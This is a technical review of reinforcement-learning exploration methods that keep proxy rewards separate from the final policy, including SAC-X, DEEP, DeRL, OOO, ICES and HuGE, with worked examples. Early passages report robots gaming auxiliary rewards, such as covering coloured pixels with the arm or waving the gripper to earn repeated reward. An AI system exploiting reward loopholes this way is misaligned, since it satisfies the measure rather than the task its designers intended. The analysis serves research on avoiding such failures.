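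Hertweck and colleagues also trained a policy on a shaped reward for reaching and grasping, a comparison that the SAC-X paper lacks. That policy learned lifting faster than their method did, and nothing in the result suggests that the shaped reward led to a worse policy. The disadvantage they name is the effort of designing the reward and measuring the block's position, which on a real robot requires calibrated cameras and object detection.

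The method can fail when the auxiliary reward has a loophole. In one experiment, part of the basket had the same colour as the block. The robot could still learn to lift the block when this area was small. When Hertweck and colleagues enlarged it, the robot at some point stopped learning to interact with the block. Instead, it shifted the average by covering coloured pixels with its arm and gripper. The reward for lifting was still correct, but the robot no longer collected the data the lifting policy needed.

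Another loophole appeared when the change reward was given for movement in the intended direction without a penalty for the reverse. The arm moved its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block, and earned reward each time. Adding the penalty makes the undiscounted rewards over any closed cycle cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so repeating the motion no longer earns a net reward. Here, the penalty is meant to keep the auxiliary policy from wasting data.

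On a real arm, the method learned to lift a block from raw images after about 9,000 episodes, or six days. Riedmiller and colleagues' arm had needed 10 hours, but with more informative rewards. The same kind of auxiliary task also worked for a quite different problem, swinging a ball on a string into a cup, which took about 4,000 episodes over three days. Hertweck and colleagues used the learned scheduler for these experiments because it makes better use of scarce data.

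### The same rewards, added together or scheduled

*What, not how* (Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues, 2020) compares shaping and scheduling more directly. A robot arm had to pick up a peg with a star-shaped tip and insert it into a matching hole. The peg sometimes lay with the tip turned the wrong way. The controls did not allow the arm to rotate a held peg around its long axis, so it had to discover another way to turn the peg, and no reward directly encouraged this.

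The designers wrote six skill rewards, for reaching the peg, opening the fingers, grasping, lifting, pushing the peg towards the hole and aligning it with the direction of insertion. For the baseline, they averaged these with the insertion reward and trained a single policy on the result using the MPO algorithm. In the SAC-X version, each skill had its own intention, and the insertion intention learned from the insertion reward alone.

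The baseline learned to reach the peg and push it close to the hole, then stopped improving. On the real robot, it never inserted the peg in ten days. The SAC-X robot made its first insertion after about 5,000 episodes, or nearly five days. After about 21 days, it succeeded in 85% of trials when the tip started in the correct orientation and in 73% when it had to be turned.

The robot found two ways to turn the peg that its designers had not planned. It could poke the tip until the peg flipped, or drop the peg on the sloping side of the basket and pick it up again, several times if necessary. It gradually abandoned poking, which was slower and often produced enough force to trigger a safety stop. No skill reward favoured either method, so this choice came from the insertion reward and from episodes ending early after a safety stop.

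This is the best evidence among these studies that the same proxies can work better as separate tasks than as parts of one reward, but it has weaknesses. Vezzani and colleagues ran each real-robot experiment only once, although the simulations used three seeds and gave the same overall result. The learning algorithms also differed. The SAC-X version used a hierarchical policy in which every task combines the same three basic movement components, so some of its advantage may come from this structure. The insertion policy therefore also shared more with the auxiliary policies than in the original SAC-X.

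The designers describe the baseline's failure as a local optimum in which the robot never obtained the reward for a successful insertion, so the failure also doesn't show that the averaged reward favoured the wrong behaviour. They acknowledge that another shaped reward might have worked, but each attempt to tune one could take days or weeks. The experiment therefore shows that scheduling helps exploration, not that it removes a bias in the final policy.

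In another run, Vezzani and colleagues used untrained networks but loaded the data from the first SAC-X run into the buffer. The robot made its first insertion after 500 new episodes and reached a 90% success rate regardless of the peg's starting orientation. Although imperfect policies had collected the reloaded data, it already contained insertions, so the new networks could learn better policies without waiting for a chance success.

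### Data collection as a problem of its own

Riedmiller, Springenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Collect & Infer*, turned this way of working into a general proposal. It is a position paper without experiments, which divides reinforcement learning into a process that collects data and a process that infers a policy from the stored data. Write D(C) for the data from a collection process C with a fixed budget of trajectories, and I(D) for the policy that the learner infers from data D. The best collection process is then the one that maximises

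J( I( D(C) ) )

where J is the expected true return. What happens during collection counts only through its effect on the final policy, so a collecting policy may perform badly at the task as long as its data are useful.

SAC-X separates the two processes but does not optimise the value of the data it collects. Its learned scheduler favours intentions that earn true reward in the current episode, which is only a stand-in for that value. For example, once the robot stacks reliably, another successful stack scores highly but may add little to the data. An attempt from an unusual position scores badly, even though it might correct an error. The 2021 paper leaves open how to define a practical objective for collecting the right data.

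The paper claims that separate data collection lets researchers add skills, models and new exploration schemes "without biasing the final task solution". The coloured basket loophole is a reason for caution, since the final policy there was worse because of what the collected data left out.

### Later uses and replacements

Later work kept the scheduled auxiliary tasks but changed the source of the rewards. In *Learning from Guided Play*, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) assumed that the true reward was unavailable for training and learned a reward for each task from expert demonstrations. Their method trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's, and rewards the robot for behaving like the expert. They illustrate the need for auxiliary tasks with a small model of block stacking, in which the agent should reach the first block, grasp it, lift it and carry it to the second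 block, but can also go straight to the second block with an empty gripper.

In this model, each action that matches the expert's earns 1 and any other action earns −1. Over a five-step episode, the correct sequence earns 5. The shortcut earns 3, because it loses 1 on the first step and then gains 1 for each of the four steps spent hovering over the second block. The learned reward therefore ranks the two correctly. But in the example, the agent takes the shortcut first, then drops the block in two attempts at the correct sequence. After these three episodes, its value estimates are 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for reaching the first block, so it settles on the shortcut. An auxiliary task that sends the agent through reaching, grasping and lifting adds the missing experience to the shared buffer, and the main policy can then learn the correct value.

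In simulated stacking, unstacking, carrying and insertion tasks, Ablett and colleagues' method outperformed the same kind of imitation learning without auxiliary tasks. They also found that a random scheduler that favoured the main task, combined half of the time with hand-written sequences of tasks, performed similarly to a learned one. To write these sequences, the designer must know a useful order in advance, whereas SAC-Q has to discover one. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) reduces the human input further, to examples of successful final states for each task. It keeps the scheduled auxiliary tasks and adds a penalty on the value estimates to make learning more stable.

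*Game On* (Zhang and Lampe, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, as the scheduler. In the prototype, a standard Gemini model proposes new tasks based on past successes and failures, breaks them down into skills and chooses which skill the robot should execute. A separate learning algorithm trains the skills from the resulting data. The vision-language model replaces the fixed list of auxiliary tasks and the table of returns, but its choices now influence where the robot explores.

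Scheduled auxiliary policies appear to have become rare in robotics papers from 2025 and 2026. Several other techniques now address the same problem of sparse rewards. Many of them build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm unrelated to SAC-X despite the similar abbreviation.

Demonstrations can replace auxiliary tasks as the source of early successes. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improves on an existing method that uses demonstrations. The average reward rose from 683 to 3,053 on a drawer-opening task with a sparse reward, and from 72 to 82 on a bucket-loading task.

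Another approach, hindsight experience replay, changes the goal after the attempt. A failed attempt to push a block to one place becomes a successful example of pushing it to where it ended up. One baseline in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) replaces the goal this way for 80% of the transitions it samples and recomputes the reward each time. Riedmiller and colleagues described SAC-X as an extension of this technique that uses meaningful auxiliary tasks instead of random goals. Relabelling needs no hand-written auxiliary rewards, but the task must be to reach a goal that the learner can swap for another.

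Some researchers schedule random noise instead of policies. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) compares 49 schedules for the noise that a robot adds to its actions, on four simulated tasks with sparse rewards. The schedules differ in how similar successive random movements are at the start and end of training. This noise contains no information about the task, so it can't direct the robot towards either the wrong object or the right one.

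Other systems do not keep the proxy and true rewards separate. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026), a vision-language model assesses a fixed set of stored episodes, and the system converts its assessments into rewards. The learner trains its action values on these rewards for the stored episodes and on the environment's reward for new ones. The proxy reward is therefore part of the final policy's training targets, so an error in the model's assessments can change which actions that policy selects, even in states that the data cover well.

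## Separate policies for exploring and for the task

SAC-X needs a policy for every auxiliary task and a scheduler to choose among them. A simpler design has only an exploring policy and a final policy.

Designers of such a system make three choices. The exploring policy can receive both the true reward and the bonus, or only the bonus. The exploring policy can collect all the data, or the final policy can help. The final policy can learn during data collection or afterward.

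Four systems combine these choices differently. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) introduced DEEP, in which both policies act together. In DeRL, by Schäfer and colleagues, only the exploring policy collects data. *Offline Pretraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes OOO (offline-to-online-to-offline), which also leaves collection to the exploring policy but trains the final policy from scratch afterward. *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes ICES, which uses separate policies for teams of agents.

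| System | Reward that drives exploration | What acts during training | When the final policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEP | Novelty bonus | Both policies combined | During collection |
| DeRL | True reward plus novelty bonus | Exploring policy | During collection |
| OOO | True reward plus novelty bonus | Exploring policy | After collection |
| ICES | Bonus for influencing what happens next | One policy or the other, at random | During collection |

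None of these systems uses a task proxy, and most of the evidence comes from novelty bonuses, but some of it also applies to task proxies. The final policy's update is the same whichever reward guided data collection, so a learner that learns poorly from another policy's data should also learn poorly when a task proxy shaped that data. The case for removing the extra reward from the final policy's training is, if anything, stronger for a task proxy, because the proxy does not fade over time as a novelty bonus should.

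The results on coverage apply less well to task proxies, because a misleading one can permanently keep the agent in the wrong part of the environment. A final policy that learns well from novelty-driven data might learn nothing from data collected using such a proxy.

### Letting both policies act

Whitney and colleagues object to adding a novelty bonus to the true reward for two reasons. First, the bonus biases the policy for as long as it stays above zero, which can be longer than a practical training run. Second, the agent adapts too slowly to changes in novelty. A policy that updates once per episode goes to the most novel state it knows and stays there until the episode ends, even though the state stops being novel after a few steps. A replay buffer makes this worse if it stores the bonus computed at the time of each visit, because the agent keeps learning from outdated bonuses.

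DEEP therefore trains a separate bonus policy on the novelty bonus alone. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is a pseudo-count, a visit count that also rises a little when the agent does something similar. The system recalculates the bonus at every update, and it updates the bonus policy often and with a high learning rate. Instability in this policy does little harm, because it doesn't have to converge. For actions that the agent has rarely tried, DEEP also mixes the learned value with an optimistic one:

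Q⁺(s, a) = w Q(s, a) + (1 − w) / (1 − γ),  with w = √( N / (N + c) )

Here c is a small constant. An untried action has w = 0, so DEEP assigns it the value of endless novelty, which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

The final policy π learns from the same buffer with the true reward. To choose an action, DEEP multiplies the probabilities from π and the bonus policy b, then rescales the products to sum to 1:

μ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) b(a | s)

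Suppose the final policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the bonus policy gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The products are 0.060, 0.117 and 0.006, so the agent takes the actions 33%, 64% and 3% of the time. It mostly takes the second action, which is not the most probable under either policy. It rarely takes the third, which is the most probable under the bonus policy, because the final policy gives it a probability of only 0.01.

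In practice, DEEP approximates this product by drawing k candidate actions from the final policy and picking one with probability proportional to b. With ten candidates, the third action would be included only about 10% of the time. Whitney and colleagues suggest that this bias towards the final policy may be useful because it keeps the agent from straying too far from behaviour relevant to the task.

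If a task proxy replaced the novelty bonus, the same rule would limit how long a bad proxy could waste data. Before the final policy has found any reward, it has no good reason to prefer one action to another, so the proxy would largely determine the choice. The proxy would lose influence as the final policy became more confident. But a final policy that is confident and wrong could block the exploration that would correct it. Whitney and colleagues recommend pairing DEEP with an algorithm that keeps its policy fairly random, such as soft actor-critic.

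The first test of DEEP used a 40 × 40 grid with one goal. Each learner started with 20 episodes from a skilled policy, which gave it enough data to find the goal. Q-learning without a bonus quickly converged on the best route and stopped exploring. When the bonus was added to the reward, the agent kept exploring and performed worse at the task. DEEP learned the route as quickly as plain Q-learning and explored far more than the agent with the added bonus.

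The larger tests used four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a harder version with sparse rewards and a narrow range of starting positions. Over eight seeds, adding the bonus to the reward made soft actor-critic worse on two of the original tasks and two of the harder ones. DEEP matched or slightly beat soft actor-critic on the original tasks and learned much faster on the harder ones. It was slower in an environment that Whitney and colleagues built as a counterexample, where the goal is tiny and so close to the start that random movement soon reaches it, because a policy that seeks novelty tends to leave the area first.

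DEEP differs from the added-bonus method in several ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of separating the policies. Some of the gain comes from adapting quickly to a bonus that keeps changing, which would not matter with a fixed task proxy. In a more informative ablation, Whitney and colleagues learned separate action values for the two rewards but trained a single policy to maximise their sum. This never did better than adding the rewards, so separate value estimates are not enough if one policy has to serve both rewards.

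ICES also lets both policies act, but by taking turns. Li and colleagues work with simulated football and the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent sees only part of the field. An agent's bonus measures how far its own action changes a model's prediction of what happens next:

bonus for agent i = D_KL[ p(z′ | s, all actions) ‖ p(z′ | s, all actions except i's) ]

Here z′ is a compressed description of the next state, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. At each step, an agent follows its bonus policy with probability α and its final policy otherwise. The final policies learn from the team's true reward, and only they remain after training.

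The bonus policies don't have to be deployed, so they can use information that the final policies will never have. In ICES, they receive information about the whole game. Without it, the win rate on a StarCraft task fell from 60% to 20%. Merging the two policies and adding the bonuses to the team's reward produced an even lower win rate.

Hidden information can also distort what the final policy learns. Suppose a pass succeeds only when a teammate is free, which happens half the time, and the passer can't see whether the teammate is free. A bonus policy that can see this might pass only when the teammate is free. All the passes in the data would then succeed, and a learner with only the passer's view would value passing at 1 instead of 0.5. This breaks Watkins and Dayan's condition that what happens next depends only on the state and the action, since the passer's view is not the full state.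 The effect is probably smaller in ICES than this example suggests, because the final policies also act and the training combines the agents' values using the full state, but none of the main ICES ablations isolates it.

### Learning without acting

In DeRL, the final policy learns while a separate policy collects data, but it takes no actions during collection. The collecting policy maximises the true reward plus λ times a novelty bonus, as an ordinary bonus-driven agent would. It is trained with A2C, an on-policy algorithm that learns a policy together with an estimate V of each state's value. Schäfer and colleagues pair this collecting policy with two kinds of learner for the final policy.

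The decoupled actor-critic version updates the final policy from the latest transitions and then discards them. For each transition it calculates the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected:

A = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

It then minimises

−ρ A log π(a | s),  with ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

Here r is the true reward and ρ is the importance sampling ratio. Minimising this loss makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The final policy can be another A2C agent or use PPO, a related algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

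The other version uses DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. It stores up to 100,000 transitions and computes its targets with a slower-changing copy of the network to keep them stable. One-step targets need no importance weights, but Schäfer and colleagues list five-step returns for this version in their appendix, so the targets may partly reflect the actions chosen by the policy that collected the data.

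They tested both versions on two small but difficult environments. In DeepSea, the agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time, and each move right carries a small penalty. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes at N = 10 and once in a billion at N = 30. In Hallway, the goal lies some distance to the right, sometimes with more empty corridor beyond it. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 1 more for every ten steps it stays there, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step it moves right or stands still. A novelty bonus helps the agent find the goal but also encourages it to leave.

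The table gives results for the simplest bonus, which is based on state counts. "Hallway 20-20" has a goal 20 cells away and 20 more cells behind that goal. Each score averages the true return over five seeds and 100 evaluations during 100,000 training episodes, so it depends on both how fast the agent learns and how well it performs at the end.

| Task | Coupled A2C | Decoupled A2C | Decoupled DQN |
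|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Hallway 10-10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Hallway 20-20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway 30-0 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |

Neither decoupled version is consistently better than the coupled agent. In DeepSea 24 and some of the harder Hallway tasks, the decoupled actor-critic methods reached high returns with up to 40% fewer episodes than the best baselines. Decoupled DQN did well on DeepSea but failed on every Hallway task. On Hallway 20-20, it scored −0.12, while the coupled A2C agent scored 0.55. An A2C agent with the same bonus collected the data for decoupled DQN, so the data probably contained many visits to the goal. The failure therefore more likely came from how DQN learned from the data than from poor exploration.

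Even the better Hallway scores are far below the optimum. On Hallway 20-20, an agent that walks to the goal and stays earns 2.6, while one that keeps stepping off the goal and back earns 0.7. With a curiosity bonus instead of counts, the best evaluation of decoupled A2C averaged 1.08, which matches what five runs would average if one stayed and four stepped back and forth. The coupled agent with that bonus had the same best score, so separating the policies did not make the rare discovery that staying is better any more common.

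The clearest benefit is that a badly chosen bonus weight does less harm to the final policy. On DeepSea 10, raising the weight λ from 1 to 100 lowered the coupled A2C agent's score from 0.99 to 0.17. Decoupled A2C fell from 0.97 to 0.58, and decoupled DQN only from 0.98 to 0.88. On Hallway 10-10 at λ = 100, the coupled agent scored −0.09 and decoupled A2C scored 0.80. When the bonus is that large, a policy trained on the sum of the task reward and the bonus mostly optimises the bonus, but the data it collects can still be useful for learning the task.

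This tolerance has limits, and a designer still has to choose a weight that produces useful data. At λ = 0.01, decoupled A2C scored 0.17 on Hallway 10-10, while the coupled agent scored 0.67. The PPO version failed on both tasks at λ = 100 with the count bonus.

### When the two policies drift apart

The importance weights in decoupled A2C become unstable when the two policies disagree. Schäfer and colleagues tracked the weights on DeepSea 14 and found that some of the sharp drops in return coincided with unstable weights. Truncating the weights with Retrace gave similar results.

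They also tried training the collecting policy without the true reward, which should make the system less sensitive to λ. This test used decoupled A2C with the count bonus for 20,000 episodes and three seeds. As expected, the two policies differed more. On DeepSea 10, the final policy still solved the task, although the collecting policy never earned high returns. On Hallway 20-20, the final policy appeared to do worse. Without the true reward, the collecting policy has no incentive to return to the goal once it is familiar, so the data contain less of the behaviour that the final policy has to learn.

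This choice would matter more with a task proxy. Novelty alone eventually brought the agent to the goal in DeepSea, but a misleading proxy might never do so. If the collecting policy also receives the true reward, it can at least return to a success it finds by chance.

To keep the two policies close, Schäfer and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

α D_KL(π ‖ μ) = α Σ π(a | s) [ log π(a | s) − log μ(a | s) ],  summed over the actions a

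The penalty is zero when the two policies agree. If the final policy takes one of two actions with probability 0.9 and the collecting policy takes it with probability 0.3, the divergence is about 0.79. Schäfer and colleagues apply such a penalty to the final policy, to the collecting policy (with the two policies swapped in the formula), or to both. For the coefficients they show, the penalty kept the policies close and made returns less variable, even when the collecting policy learned from the bonus alone.

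However, a penalty on the final policy can reintroduce the proxy's bias. For a single decision with known action values, the policy that maximises expected value minus the penalty is

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / α )

The final policy therefore starts from the collecting policy's action probabilities and adjusts them according to the true values. In the earlier two-route example, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one 0.81, but the proxy leads the collecting policy to take the long route 95% of the time. The final policy takes the short route only 11% of the time with α = 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with α = 0.01. Whenever α is above about 0.031, it takes the long route more often than the short one, even though its values are correct and its reward contains no proxy.

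Penalising the collecting policy avoids this, since the final policy's loss then depends only on the true reward. However, the collecting policy explores less, because it has to stay near what the final policy already does. If the proxy may be wrong, it is safer to penalise the collecting policy than the final one.

### Retraining after collection

OOO trains its final policy on a fixed dataset instead of a changing stream of data. The collecting policy first trains on any existing data, using the true reward plus a bonus. It then acts for a fixed number of steps while still learning from that sum. Afterward, OOO trains the final policy from scratch on every stored transition, using a pessimistic algorithm and the true reward alone. This last stage requires more computation but no further interaction with the environment.

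Mark and colleagues illustrate this with a point that has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The point starts near (0, 0.5) and the goal is at (1, 0.15). The wall stands halfway between them and runs from a height of 0.1 to 1.2. The point moves at most 0.05 units per step, so the shortest route over the wall, about 2.0 units long, takes roughly 41 steps, and the shortest route under it, about 1.1 units long, takes roughly 23. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and it is discounted over time, so the shorter route is better. But all 100 trajectories in the initial data go over the wall.

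A learner without a bonus explores only near these trajectories and keeps going over the wall. Because this route already earns the reward, only a large bonus draws the agent away. Mark and colleagues use a bonus of 5 divided by the square root of the visit count, so something the agent has done about 25 times still earns a bonus of 1, as much as reaching the goal. With this bonus, the agent explores widely and sometimes reaches the goal by going under the wall. But its policy is now worse than the one learned without a bonus, and an agent following the best policy for the combined reward wouldn't try to reach the goal.

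The stored trajectories contain the parts of the optimal route, such as a move down towards the gap in one episode and a move from the gap to the goal in another, but none follows the whole route. An off-policy learner can join these parts because each update uses the estimated value of the next state, regardless of which episode visited it. The retrained policy takes the short route under the wall long before the bonus has faded.

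In the larger experiments, the bonus comes from random network distillation (RND). A fixed network with random weights turns each state into a vector, and a second network learns to predict that vector. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is low for states similar to those already seen. In practice the bonus did not fade, and on one of the two tasks where Mark and colleagues plotted it, its average rose during training.

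They tested OOO on three tasks with a simulated robot hand and three in a simulated kitchen, starting from existing data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a pessimistic algorithm, averaged 66.7 alone and 84.3 with OOO over five seeds. The largest gain, from 23 to 61, was on moving an object with the hand. But the IQL baseline in this comparison had no exploration bonus, so better exploration accounts for part of the improvement. Separate learning curves include IQL with the RND bonus, and OOO retrained on the data it collected. The bonus alone improved on plain IQL in most tasks, and retraining generally improved performance further. On the object-moving task, the bonus alone made performance worse, but retraining on the same data made it much better.

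OOO improved results less consistently when combined with Cal-QL, another algorithm for moving from existing data to online learning. After 250,000 steps, it raised the average from 65.6 to 75.0, but two kitchen tasks got worse, one from 85 to 71.6 and the other from 70.5 to 69, which is within the margin of error. The remaining kitchen task improved the most, from 65 to 96.5, but with extra tuning, as Mark and colleagues halved the width of the value network's layers for the retraining stage. They acknowledge that the result can be sensitive to such settings, which are hard to choose without testing policies in the environment.

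The gains were larger when the existing data contained no successes. Mark and colleagues cut demonstrations of hammering a nail so short that most showed only the start of grasping the hammer. IQL scored 6 and OOO scored 104. In a maze task with all data near the goal removed, a simulated four-legged robot's score rose from 0 to 21.

They also ran two locomotion tasks with sparse rewards and no existing data. RLPD, an efficient off-policy algorithm, never succeeded without a bonus. With one, its success rate averaged 27.5%, and OOO raised this to 73%. Results varied widely between runs, particularly for the four-legged robot, whose success rate rose from 18% to 48% with standard errors of about 15 points. These results also required a larger bonus weight and extra training on successful transitions, so separating the policies was not the only change.

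### What makes retraining work

Starting from scratch could help independently of the bonus by avoiding primacy bias, where heavy training on early data can reduce a network's ability to learn from later data. To test this, Mark and colleagues trained a new policy on the same data but kept the bonus in its reward. They froze the network that computes the bonus so that the reward stayed fixed.

This policy did substantially worse than one retrained on the true reward alone. It had a new network and all the same data, but its objective still favoured unfamiliar states over finishing the task. Better learning can't fix that, because it only makes the policy better at maximising the wrong objective. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that including the bonus in the objective is itself harmful, and the same argument applies to a task proxy.

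Training the final policy from scratch still helps. In the maze with missing goal data, a new network trained at each evaluation clearly outperformed one that started from the previous final policy's weights.

The choice of learning algorithm also matters. IQL learns from stored data without needing the value of any action that the data do not contain. It estimates the value V(s) with an asymmetric squared error. At the common setting τ = 0.9, this error weights an underestimate of an action's value nine times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, so V(s) ends up near the value of the best actions in the data. IQL then trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the stored actions, weighting each by exp((Q − V)/β), where β is a temperature.

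Mark and colleagues compared this with TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, on two tasks. Given the same data, TD3 failed to learn a useful policy and its value estimates exploded. TD3's targets use the action that the current policy would choose, even if the data don't include it. If the estimate for that action is too high, the final policy will favour it, but the action won't be tried during data collection, so the mistake won't be corrected. This problem, called extrapolation error, affects DEEP less because the final policy helps to choose actions during collection, which tests its value estimates. Pessimistic value estimates are more necessary when the final policy plays no part in collection.

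However, TD3 with the RND bonus scored only 0 and 1 on the same two tasks even when it collected its own data, so it may be a poor algorithm for them in any case. The exploding values are therefore better evidence of extrapolation error than the low scores.

Pessimism can also make a state's value too low when its best action is rare in the data. With τ = 0.9, suppose a state has one action worth 1 and another worth 0. If each makes up half the data, IQL estimates the state's value at 0.9. If the good action makes up only 5%, the estimate falls to 0.32, although that action is still worth 1. Over a long task, such underestimates accumulate as values pass back from state to state. IQL's final step has a similar effect, because the weighted imitation leads to the same formula as the divergence penalty, with β in place of α. A collecting policy that rarely takes the right action can therefore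 influence the final policy through both the values and the imitation.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters in practice, though it uses fixed datasets rather than a policy that collects data. Its method uses learned values to choose among candidate actions. Values from plain Q-learning worked better than values from IQL in most environments, and improved the result on a set of puzzles by 212.8%. The paper attributes the gap to IQL's cautious value estimates, which weaken the influence of rare successes in the data. So cautious estimates may be unnecessary when something else restricts the policy's actions.

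For the sparse locomotion tasks, Mark and colleagues dealt with rare successes by oversampling them. The learner draws from the transitions that earned a reward of 1 with probability α, and from the whole buffer otherwise. Only the final policy trains this way, so the collecting policy doesn't change. Oversampling improved the retrained policy in their tests.

It can also distort the values if outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 transitions, ten of which are attempts at a risky action. One attempt succeeded, and no other transition earned a reward. If half of all draws come from successes, that one success accounts for about 99% of the draws for this action, and the learner estimates the action's value at about 0.99 instead of 0.1. Selecting data by outcome biases the estimates even though the selection uses the true reward. In an environment without randomness, the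 same action in the same state always has the same result, so oversampling changes only how often the learner trains on it.

The final policy can also guide later exploration. In one environment, Mark and colleagues periodically retrained it and then continued collecting data starting from its weights. This greatly improved the returns during data collection but made no meaningful difference to the final policy.

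*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy to maximise a novelty signal may be fundamentally inefficient in environments where rewards are very hard to find. It explores with a tree search guided by uncertainty instead of a learned policy.

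## Human and model judgements that only choose where to explore

The exploring policies described so far learn from a reward. People and language models can also guide exploration with judgements that no policy is trained to maximise, such as which of two states looks closer to finishing the task.

### How HuGE works

Torne and colleagues call their system HuGE, for Human Guided Exploration. The agent has to reach a given goal state g, such as three blocks stacked in the right order. Its policy π(a | s, g) takes the current state and a goal, so the agent can also aim for any state it has visited. The true reward is 1 if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends.

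From time to time, the system shows a person two visited states and asks which is closer to the goal. It uses the answers to train a network that gives each state a score f(s, g), according to the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choices:

P(s₁ is closer than s₂) = exp f(s₁, g) / [ exp f(s₁, g) + exp f(s₂, g) ]

States that people judge to be closer get higher scores. If two states score 3 and 1, the model predicts that a person will choose the first as closer 88% of the time.

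HuGE then picks a visited state b for the agent to return to, with probability

p(b | g) = exp( α f(b, g) ) / Σ exp( α f(s, g) ),  summed over all visited states s

The paper calls f a distance and puts a minus sign before α. But its training formula gives closer states higher values, so the sign must be positive for the agent to head towards the goal. The constant α sets how strongly the scores affect which visited state is chosen. At α = 0, all visited states are equally likely to be chosen. At α = 1, the state that scores 3 is about 7 times as likely as the one that scores 1, and at α = 3 it is about 400 times as likely.

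The policy tries to reach the chosen state. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, the agent takes random actions for a fixed number of steps, which may bring it to new states.

The policy learns from these trajectories by imitation, with the goals relabelled as in hindsight experience replay. If the agent took action aₜ in state sₜ and was in state sₜ₊ₕ some h steps later, HuGE treats aₜ as the correct action for reaching sₜ₊ₕ and trains the policy to imitate it, by maximising

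log π( aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊ₕ )

The scores don't appear in this loss, so HuGE passes the test for using a proxy only to guide exploration.

### What HuGE achieved

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks with four runs each. A program answered the comparisons, using a hand-written reward based mostly on distance. HuGE eventually performed about as well as a version that always returned to the best state.

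Two baselines used the same hand-written reward. One learned a reward function from comparisons and trained a policy to maximise it, while the other maximised the hand-written reward directly. The table gives the average final distance from the goal, in each task's own units.

| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
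| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

Maximising the hand-written reward worked well on the two navigation tasks. It failed on stacking and castle building, where HuGE succeeded with comparisons based on the same reward. However, both baselines used PPO, which learns only from its latest data, while HuGE reuses old trajectories, so part of the gap may come from the learning algorithm. Relabelled imitation without human guidance also failed on the harder tasks, so the guidance helped.

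In the simulated kitchen, the agent learned faster with people's labels than with the program's answers. The 2,678 labels came from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, most of whom needed only a couple of minutes. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, not robotics experts.

A real robot arm learned to pick up and place objects using about 130 labels from one person over 20 hours (30 hours according to the appendix). Another experiment used 150 labels over six hours to teach an arm to draw the letter U. Both policies also started from five imperfect human demonstrations.

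To test the effect of wrong answers, Torne and colleagues added random noise to the distances behind the program's comparisons in the four-room task. The agent took longer to learn but still succeeded. In one noisy run, the scores had three peaks, only one at the goal. An agent maximising those scores could have settled on a wrong peak, but HuGE sent the agent to all three, and it learned to reach each one.

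Random noise is a fairly mild test because it makes the choice of states more uniform. A consistent mistake, such as always preferring a dead end, would keep sending the agent back there. The paper also tests missing comparisons and a score network that stops learning early, but not consistent mistakes.

### Whether the learned policy is unbiased

Torne and colleagues claim that the policy learns unbiased paths to visited goals. This is true in a limited sense of whether the policy reaches those goals, but not of the route it takes.

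In the earlier two-route example, 95% of episodes take the long route. Every episode reaches the goal, so relabelling marks both choices at Start as correct. A policy that imitates these episodes takes the long route 95% of the time, although Q-learning would find the short route from the same data. In HuGE, if people wrongly judged Detour to be closer to the goal, the agent would keep returning there, which could cause this imbalance.

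HuGE's own measure does not penalize the long route if it fits within the time limit. With γ = 0.9, though, the imitating policy gets a discounted return of about 0.81 instead of 0.9. If the detour were also risky, the policy would succeed less often.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, analysed this kind of learning in general. They show that it combines two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all the goals it was pursuing:

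β(a | s) = Σ p(g | s) β(a | s, g),  summed over the goals g

Here β(a | s, g) is the collecting policy's behaviour when it pursues g, and p(g | s) is how often it was pursuing g when it visited s. The second step reweights the averaged actions:

π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) β(a | s)

Q(s, a, g) measures how likely the agent is to reach g after action a, with later arrivals counting for less. The reweighting improves on the averaged behaviour. But the averaging mixes in actions the agent took for other goals, which can do more harm than the reweighting corrects.

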